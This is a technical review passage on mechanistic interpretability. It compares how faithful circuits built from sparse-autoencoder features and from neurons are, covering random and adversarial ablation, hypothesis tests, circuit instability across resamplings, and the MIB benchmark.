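The replication's circuits consist of the model's own units, not SAE features. Cancellation, amplification and shortcuts on narrow prompts don't depend on the kind of unit, so they can affect any circuit scored by ablation. Changed roles are a particular concern for SAE circuits because researchers label features from their activations in the intact model, but the faithfulness test recomputes those activations with most of the model ablated. Researchers can check whether a label still applies by comparing the feature's activations in the two runs, which takes little compute.

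The pressure from the search may not apply to the method of Marks and colleagues, which selects features by their estimated individual effects and computes the faithfulness score afterwards, so it doesn't directly optimise that score. Selecting features this way also protects against the simplest kind of cancellation. In the example with three nodes, B and C each change m by 5, so both would pass any reasonable threshold. But if 100 features contributed 0.05 each and another 100 contributed −0.05 each, a threshold of 0.1 would exclude all 200. A researcher who tries several thresholds and ablation methods and reports the best result also reintroduces some optimisation of the score. The 86-node circuit has a low score of 0.21, which suggests that nobody tuned it to score well.

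Selecting features by their average effect can also miss the features that matter most on some prompts. In a study of Gemma 2 2B, each prompt gave a few words with their first letters and ended with a word that starts with E. The task metric was the logit for "E" minus the average logit for the other 25 letters. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two features in a layer 5 SAE had attributions about ten times higher than any other, so a small circuit would naturally keep those two. But on about 20% of the prompts, a different feature was the most important.

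The missing feature's direction was usually almost perpendicular to those of the two main features, so it usually wasn't a near-duplicate of either. Its cosine similarity with either of them exceeded 0.025 in only 6% of these cases, compared with nearly a quarter of all features in the SAE. Random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would exceed that threshold about as often as the SAE's features overall, so the missing features were, if anything, less similar to the main ones than chance would predict. They may be backups that become active when the main features don't, or features for particular words.

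The study identified failures by ranking features and did not build or score circuits. On some of the 20% of prompts where another feature ranked first, the two main features might have ranked just below it and still produced the right answer. The study also covered only one task and one layer. Still, a researcher could easily describe the two features as the model's way of recognising an initial E, even though another feature contributes more on one prompt in five.

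### Shifted prompts, random circuits and hypothesis tests

Ordinary held-out prompts would not have exposed the shortcut in the pronoun circuits, because the two people would still have had different genders. A useful test set has to break a pattern the circuit might rely on. For the agreement circuit, the test set could include sentences where both nouns have the same number, or where the relative clause is much longer. The standard for comparison is the intact model's results on the new prompts, since a faithful circuit should also fail where the model fails.

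Random circuits provide another kind of baseline, since a score of 0.8 is unimpressive if most subsets of the same size reach 0.7. Each of the 75 circuits from Bayat Makou and colleagues outperformed all 100 random circuits with the same number of connections. This baseline is easy to beat, because the random connections didn't have to form paths from input to output.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared four published circuits from trained transformers with larger random circuits built from complete paths. The circuits for identifying indirect objects and for choosing a later year were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The circuits for Python documentation and for repeating an earlier sequence (induction) were more faithful than random circuits with 30%, so all four clearly aren't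 arbitrary parts of the model.

Beating a random circuit doesn't rule out the problem with the nonsense task, because the random circuit hasn't been optimised. A fairer control runs the same search, with the same freedom to optimise, where there is nothing to find, as in the nonsense task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al.) recommends running the whole method on a copy of the network with randomised weights. For narrower questions, it suggests using partly trained networks or networks with a single randomised block.

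Shi and colleagues also turn the usual criteria into three strict hypothesis tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half the prompts. With the tolerance they use, the circuit's share has to be between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** after ablation of the circuit, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship with the intact model's scores.
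- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from an irrelevant path. To get irrelevant paths for comparison, they add random ones to the circuit.

Two circuits that a compiler had written into small transformers passed all three tests. Of the four circuits from trained models, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, the documentation circuit passed only the minimality test, and the indirect-object and later-year circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

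The equivalence test uses only which score is higher on each prompt, the circuit's or the model's, so a circuit that loses the behaviour on half the prompts and doubles it on the other half would pass. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data don't show a violation. This is more likely with few prompts, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss real violations. But with thousands of prompts, even a tiny, consistent difference from the model is enough to fail the equivalence test.

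On the indirect-object and later-year tasks, ablating the circuit with values from matched prompts did more damage than ablating the entire model the same way. Replacing everything gives the model's output on the matched prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Severe damage after removing a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the circuit contains the whole mechanism.

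### Random and adversarial ablation

The usual faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, which is exactly the condition under which hidden contributions can cancel. Ablating different subsets separates them. In the three-node example, let B and C keep fractions r and s of their contributions, so that

m = 3 + 5(r − s)

With r and s drawn at random between 0 and 1, m still averages 3 but is negative in 8% of draws. An adversary, an algorithm that searches for the most damaging values, would find r = 0 and s = 1, where m is −2.

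Random draws become much less effective when many small contributions cancel. If we split B into 100 nodes that contribute 0.05 each and C into 100 that contribute −0.05 each, and draw a separate fraction for every node, the random changes mostly offset each other and m almost always stays between 2.4 and 3.6. The adversary can still reduce m to −2 by ablating all the positive nodes.

Bushnaq and colleagues show how large the difference can be in a real four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into thousands of simple pieces and looked for circuits made of these pieces. After "The princess lost", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table gives the probability of "her" for two circuits under three treatments of the pieces left out of each circuit.

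| Circuit | All other pieces ablated | Random partial ablation | Adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two plausible pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. The circuit also works on "The lady lost", so a test on a similar new prompt wouldn't have exposed its weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues found this circuit without using random or adversarial ablation in the search. When they added random ablation, they got a circuit with 14 pieces, and the adversary still reduced the probability below 0.0005.

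The six pieces aren't spurious, since they correspond almost exactly to the most influential ones in the two main pathways of the larger circuit. But they don't suppress the pathways that promote other words. That also explains why the small circuit is more confident than the model, which is itself a warning sign. The larger circuit is incomplete too, since the adversary lowers its probability below the model's 0.586.

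Such ablations matter in practice because researchers hope to combine explanations of single behaviours into an account of the whole model. Suppose a circuit for another task contains C but not B. Adding C to the circuit for verbs gives 3 − 5 = −2, so two circuits that each pass their own test produce the wrong verb when combined. Bushnaq and colleagues require robustness to every combination of ablations mainly to prevent this kind of failure.

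An unrestricted adversary can also break a good circuit. Suppose a circuit gives m = 3, and 10,000 nodes outside it add random noise, half contributing 0.001 each and half −0.001. The noise sums to 0, so random ablation barely changes m. But the adversary can ablate just the 5,000 positive nodes, which again lowers m to −2. Most people would still say that the circuit, not the noise, explains the behaviour.

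One solution is to make the adversary use the same ablation on a whole batch of prompts. If the sign of each node's noise varies at random between prompts, the best shared ablation for 128 prompts lowers m by only about 0.35 on average. The adversary can still expose contributions that cancel in the same way on every prompt.

The strength of the adversary still matters under this restriction. Bushnaq and colleagues optimised one ablation for a batch of 128 texts, leaving intact the pieces that their method identified as important on each token. The KL divergence from the intact model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. They would like to improve on this, but they don't think complete robustness is necessary or even desirable. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that people might realistically perform when studying or editing the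 model.

That seems a sensible standard for SAE circuits too, although these results concern pieces of weight matrices. A researcher could move random groups of features outside the circuit partway towards their replacement values, then choose the groups adversarially for a whole batch. The random version needs only extra runs of the model, while the adversarial version needs gradients and a rule for when to stop the search. Causal scrubbing tests more of the explanation than either, but may reject almost every explanation.

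### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a strict test may accept more than one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to check almost every possibility. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations.

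The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in harmless connections, and the test required only that each circuit give the right answer on its own, so many of them might fail a test that ablates subsets of the rest of the network. The logic-gate readings are harder to dismiss, because they assign different steps to the same neurons.

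In larger models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found many circuits that seem to describe the same mechanism. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and the researchers extracted separate circuits for words of different frequencies. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits extracted from different samples of the same frequency range had an average overlap of 0.385 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit). At that overlap, two circuits of 1,000 connections each would share about 556. Circuits for different frequency ranges overlapped only slightly less, at 0.366.

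Further tests suggested that the model processes rare and common words in the same way. In the four models larger than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Connections found for only one range helped the other ranges 81–97% as much as they helped their own. The researchers could also exchange internal activations between frequency ranges. As a control, they trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms, and their tests detected a difference. They found a similar pattern for subject–verb agreement, but didn't examine SAE features.

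Different circuits are therefore a problem only if they lead to different predictions. The copying circuits transferred well between frequency ranges, but the pronoun circuits from the 2026 replication behaved very differently on same-gender prompts when only the random seed used in training changed.

Some variation comes from noisy estimates. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the prompts used to build circuits, and the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was about half the mean. For a common gradient-based estimate of the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. When many estimates lie close to the selection threshold, a small change in the data can add or remove many connections.

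The circuit also depended on the method's settings. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to choose a later year, changing how the method combined scores and which replacement values it used produced one circuit with 28 connections and another with 10. These circuits gave a different answer from the model on 19% and 20% of prompts, yet they shared only three connections. Méloux and colleagues stress that such instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, since more data or better estimates might reduce it. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamplings is above 0.8.

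The features available for an SAE circuit can vary before anyone selects a node, because SAEs trained from different random starting points can share few features. The features also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data and compared their features with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of features had a close match. With 50 million, 29% did. Comparing the feature lists of two circuits built on different SAEs therefore wouldn't show whether the circuits give conflicting descriptions of the model, but ablating each circuit in the same model and comparing the effects might.

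## Comparing faithfulness across features, neurons and methods

Researchers can ablate two circuits in the same model and compare the effects, even if the circuits have no units in common. But the results are directly comparable only if the tests were alike, and published tests of SAE circuits differ in many ways. The table describes the tests that Marks and colleagues ran on Pythia-70M, Arora and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, and Li and Subramani on Gemma 2 2B.

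| | Pythia-70M | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Preference for the right verb | Preference for the right verb | Accuracy lost on six tasks |
| Part ablated | Everything outside the circuit, or the circuit | Everything outside the circuit, or the circuit | The circuit |
| Replacement value | Position-specific mean | Mean | Zero |
| SAE error | A node | A node | Frozen |
| Attribution method | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients and relevance patching | Mainly integrated gradients |
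| What counts as one unit | A feature at one token position | A feature at one token position | A feature at all positions |

To compare two kinds of unit fairly, researchers have to use the same metric, prompts, replacement values, data for computing those values, and treatment of errors. They also have to start at the same layer and ablate either nodes in both cases or edges in both cases. A test that starts at a later layer leaves more of the model intact, so it needs fewer nodes to reach the same score.

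The attribution method determines which units enter the circuit. Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, picked after their main analysis, that uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". One method ranked features by how their activations vary with the answer. Ablating its top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Li and Subramani compared integrated gradients and relevance patching, two methods that estimate the effects of interventions. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average. The circuits that integrated gradients gave for different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

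Even with all these settings fixed, the empty circuit can differ between features and neurons. Under mean ablation it doesn't, provided that both describe the same activation, because the SAE's decomposition is a sum:

mean of x = Σᵢ (mean of fᵢ) vᵢ + b + mean of ε

Setting every coordinate of x to its mean gives the left-hand side, and setting every feature and the error to their means gives the right-hand side. Both leave the model in the same state, so m(∅) is the same. Under zero ablation, setting every coordinate to zero gives the zero vector, while setting every feature and the error to zero gives b. The two values of m(∅) can then differ, so circuits that preserve the behaviour equally well can get different faithfulness scores.

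### The number of nodes

Researchers usually compare circuits at equal size, but the number of nodes is a poor measure of size. An error node counts as one node but passes on a whole vector (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B). Papers also count nodes differently. If a plural feature matters at three token positions, Marks et al. and Arora et al. count three nodes, but Li and Subramani count one.

The number of candidate nodes also matters. Specifying 100 features from a dictionary of 32,768 takes about 975 bits, while specifying 100 coordinates from 512 takes about 360. The feature circuit therefore has a longer description than a coordinate circuit with the same number of nodes, and it is selected from far more possible combinations.

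A circuit can have few enough nodes for a person to inspect but far too many connections (edges) to follow. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and removed the weakest connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness score just above 0.8.

### From 1,500 neurons to 200

Marks and colleagues found that about 1,500 neurons explained only half of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, while fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of it. Eliminating that performance required ablating hundreds of neurons but only a few feature nodes. This looked like strong evidence that features are a much better unit for circuits than neurons.

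However, their "neurons" were the coordinates of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, rather than MLP neurons, whose activations come straight out of the nonlinear function. The second matrix in an MLP block spreads each MLP neuron's activation over many output coordinates. For example, if an MLP neuron has activation 2 and writes along the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the block's output is (1, 1, 1, 1). A circuit built from MLP neurons needs one node to keep this signal, while a circuit built from output coordinates needs four. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, preserving half of a signal spread evenly over all of them would take 2,048 nodes. An SAE trained on the same output can recover the direction as a single feature, so part of its advantage came from the choice of axes for the neurons.

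Arora and colleagues therefore used the activations inside the MLP, before the second matrix. On Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Because the second matrix is linear, setting all the neurons to their means gives the mean output, so neurons, output coordinates and SAE features of the output can be compared using the same m(∅).

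With integrated gradients, the SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits. The second change was to use relevance patching (RelP) as the attribution method. Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies the change in a node's activation by a gradient, but it calculates the gradient with the attention patterns, the divisors in the normalisation layers and the nonlinear factor in each neuron held constant at their values on the prompt. Each MLP neuron in Llama also multiplies two numbers that depend on the same input, and multiplying the gradient by the input counts this product twice, so RelP halves the gradient. For example, if the two numbers are 2x and x, the neuron's value at x = 3 is 6 × 3 = 18. The gradient is 4x = 12, which gives 12 × 3 = 36, and halving it gives the correct total of 18.

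These changes affect only the scores used to select the nodes. Arora and colleagues still tested the resulting circuits on the original model. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needs ten, and it found better neurons. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and complement scores, averaged over the four agreement tasks. RelP helped the SAEs much less. Circuits of MLP-output features improved slightly, and circuits of residual-stream features didn't improve.

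### What the neuron result means for SAEs

The result removes one of the main arguments for building circuits from SAE features, which was that neuron circuits are too large. It is more convincing because the test favored the SAEs. Their circuits could include error nodes, each counted as one node, while neuron circuits have no error term.

But the figure of 200 doesn't correct the figure of 1,500 for Pythia-70M, because Arora and colleagues tested a model over 100 times larger, with a different kind of MLP. They suggest that newer MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers, may let a model represent more features while still using few neurons at a time. If so, neurons could be a worse unit in Pythia-70M than in Llama, however carefully researchers select them. The SAEs for Llama also had 8 features per dimension of the activation, compared with 64 for Pythia-70M. Width doesn't seem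 to explain much, since SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features gave circuits of similar size in Gemma 2 2B. In the two Gemma models, the neurons came close to the SAE features, a weaker result than the one for Llama.

The 200 neurons also account for a smaller part of the model than the circuits in Pythia-70M did. When the circuit consists of MLP neurons, the test replaces only the other MLP neurons. The attention blocks keep running and can still move information about the subject's number to the end of the sentence. Marks and colleagues' circuits had to account for the attention outputs and the residual stream as well. This doesn't affect the comparison between MLP neurons and SAE features of MLP outputs, because attention keeps running in both cases, but it is a good reason not to compare the 200 neurons in one paper with the 100 features in the other.

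A small circuit can still be hard to understand. In Marks and colleagues' study, crowdworkers rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, though the neurons were again output coordinates. Some of the neurons that Arora and colleagues found for agreement are clearly related to grammar. One is active on plural nouns in several languages. Another is harder to label because it takes positive values on the English word "it" and negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

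Arora and colleagues' longest case study shows that neurons can support a readable explanation, with some work. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Earlier work with cross-layer transcoders had found the same groups in a different model. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. In most of a set of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that reasonably complete neuron circuits are still too large for people to interpret easily. The remaining argument for using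 SAE features in circuits is that they may be easier to read, which faithfulness scores don't measure.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani argue that a circuit should also be consistent, meaning that the same units recur across prompts, and specific, meaning that it matters more for its own task than the circuits of other tasks do.

To measure consistency, they extract a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The task circuit contains every unit that appears in at least half of them, and reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. If four prompts have the circuits {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D} and {A, E}, the task circuit is {A} and reuse is 50%. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average drop when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks. They also measure necessity,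 which compares the circuit with random units:

necessity = (accuracy without random units − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

With accuracies of 80%, 20% and 90%, necessity would be (80 − 20) / 90 = 0.67. The comparison with random units is needed because removing any large part of a model does some damage.

In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were similar to neuron circuits. On the four tasks where the circuits mattered, necessity was 0.57–0.75 for features and 0.61–1.03 for neurons. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks had a gap of about zero, because removing them damaged other tasks about as much as their own.

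Consistency showed the opposite pattern. Heads and MLP blocks had 91–100% reuse on every task, while neurons averaged 9.4% and features 17.3%. Most of the difference between features and neurons comes from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Without addition, the averages would be about 12.6% for features and 10.5% for neurons. On logic problems and science questions, only 2–5% of a prompt's features belonged to the task circuit. SAEs with four times as many features gave nearly the same results on the three tasks with the highest reuse, which suggests that reuse is not low because SAEs split general features into many narrow ones.

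The feature circuits were also about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, with 226 units on average against 2,242. The procedure largely fixed this ratio in advance, which makes the comparison less informative. For neurons, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all 239,616, or about 24,000 per prompt. For features, they took the top 10% of those whose activation differed between the prompt and its counterfactual, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The starting circuits therefore differed in size by a factor of 8 to 22. The feature circuits achieved a similar necessity with a tenth of the units, but many of the 2,242 neurons may have been superfluous. A fairer test would compare the top 10% of features with the top 1% of neurons, since these sets are about the same size.

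Specificity is a separate virtue from faithfulness. If every task depends on the first MLP block, an accurate circuit for any task must contain it, and omitting it to make the circuit more specific would make it less faithful. Li and Subramani themselves suggest that models may reuse the same general-purpose parts for good reason. Specificity adds information about the task. A circuit that is equally important for grammar and arithmetic may describe the model correctly but expl ​ains little about how the model chooses a verb.

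Whether a faithful circuit must also be consistent across prompts depends on how general the claim is. A model could use different features for "athlete" and "secretary", and two circuits with little overlap could then each be faithful to its own prompt. But "this is how the model handles agreement" is a claim about all such sentences. If the 226 shared features are only a small part of what the model uses on any one of them, that claim is incomplete, even if the circuit for each sentence is accurate. Low reuse may also just be the result of noisy scores from the method. Li and Subramani's results don't show how faithful the shared circuits are, because they ablated the circuits but never tested whether the circuits could do the task alone.

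### A common benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), standardizes most of these settings. It provides four tasks (indirect objects, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions), matched counterfactuals for every prompt, and four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It scores every circuit by the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual's right answer, and takes replacement values from the counterfactual prompt. Researchers can develop their methods on public data, but the ranking depends on a private test set.

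The benchmark scores a method across many circuit sizes, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one. Each method has to supply circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. With f(k) as the faithfulness score of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, the two summary scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures faithfulness because it depends on how close a circuit's scores are to 1, the score of a circuit that matches the model. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when scores are higher, even above 1. If a method's circuits scored 1.5 at every size, its CPR would be 1.5, better than the 1 of a method that always matched the model, but its CMD would be 0.5 instead of the ideal 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition based on the benchmark,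 suggests using CPR to find the parts that help a model do well and CMD to explain the model's whole algorithm, including undesirable behaviour.

Both scores give little weight to small circuits, because the integrals run over k on a linear scale and circuits with less than 1% of the edges cover only 1% of the range. Suppose one method matches the model with 0.1% of the edges, while another scores 0 with up to 1% of the edges and matches the model from 2% onward. The second method needs 20 times as many edges, but its CMD is only about 0.014 worse. The difference in size would matter a great deal to someone looking for a circuit small enough to read.

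Scores also depend a lot on whether the search and the test use the same replacement values. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it selected edges with counterfactual values and 0.29 when it used means, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the test uses counterfactual values. The order reversed in a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, where they could measure directly how well each method separated the true edges from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution patching scored 0.78 with means and 0.73 with counterfactual values. The difference is small and comes from one model, but it suggests that the method with the best CMD isn't always the best at finding the right edges.

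Measuring each edge's effect exactly, rather than estimating it, didn't guarantee a good circuit. On the indirect object task in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the exact method had a worse CMD (0.49) than integrated gradients (0.02). Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow. They also point out that the effect of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

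This part of the benchmark does not include SAE circuits. Its circuits consist of attention heads, MLP blocks or neurons, and Mueller and colleagues measure them on one scale by counting part of a module as a fraction of its edges. If a module has 4,096 neurons and 100 outgoing edges, each neuron counts as 100 / 4,096, or about 0.02 edges. Each SAE feature could similarly count as 1/32,768 of a module, but there is no obvious way to count the error term. Counting it as one more feature would add almost nothing to the circuit's size, while counting it as 4,096 numbers would add as much as the whole module. The benchmark would also need a rule for whether to ablate, freeze or drop the errors.

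SAEs do appear in the second part of the benchmark, which tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a model. When the model adds 17 and 25, for example, it may represent that it has to carry a one. Researchers replace the values of the features thought to hold this variable with their values from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the right features, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. For the carry variable in Gemma 2 2B, SAE features succeeded in 32% of cases on average across layers and ordinary coordinates in 33%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 38% and 47%. SAE features therefore gave no advantage here, but the test covers only single variables, and features that do poorly on it could still be useful in a circuit.

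The benchmark also tests RelP independently. RelP's average CMD was 0.08, the same as plain attribution patching's. Arora and colleagues, who ran RelP on Llama 3.1 8B, describe it as the best attribution method there. The benchmark's circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so RelP's large improvement for individual neurons doesn't carry over to coarser units.

### The residual replacement model

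In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues report an improvement in faithfulness of up to 1.6 times. Their models classify images, so the result provides little direct evidence about language models. Despite its name, their method describes the residual stream at each layer with SAE features and error terms, not transcoders. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly each node affects nodes in the next layer.

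The metric is the logit of the right class minus the average logit of all classes. Kim and colleagues calculate faithfulness scores for circuits of several sizes, replacing the other nodes with their median values, and report the area under the curve as a percentage. They count any score above 1 as 1, so a circuit that overshoots the model does as well as one that matches it. These are their results for three models on 1,500 images:

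| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features selected by their connections | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Neurons, with the same selection and correction | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The factor of 1.6 (82.3 / 52.2) is the improvement for CLIP from correcting the gradients, which are noisy in this kind of model. For the other two models, the factor is about 1.3. The baseline is the paper's own method with ordinary gradients, so the figure does not measure how features compare with neurons.

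Feature circuits scored 1.5 to 2.5 times as high as neuron circuits, but this comparison has the same weakness as the one on Pythia-70M. The method works on the residual stream, so its neurons are presumably coordinates of that stream rather than activations inside the MLPs. Median ablation could also put the two scores on different scales, because the empty circuit can be in a different state for features and for neurons. A feature that is off more than half the time has a median of 0, while a coordinate's median can be any number, and the median of a sum, unlike the mean, need not equal the sum of the medians.

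As in Llama, the score of the neuron circuits in ViT depended heavily on the attribution method. Correcting the gradients raised it from 26.3 to 61.4. Random neurons scored 24.9, so a researcher who used only the uncorrected gradients would have concluded that neurons were useless for circuits.

Kim and colleagues also measured how well the connections in a circuit reflect real influence between features. They ablated the circuit's features in one layer and recorded how much the activations of its features in later layers fell. In ViT, the average fall was 35.6% for random circuits, 48.6% for circuits found with ordinary gradients and 54.5% for circuits found with corrected ones. The correction therefore improved how well the circuits describe the model's intermediate steps much less than how well they reproduce its choice of class, where the faithfulness score rose from 74.2 to 94.1.
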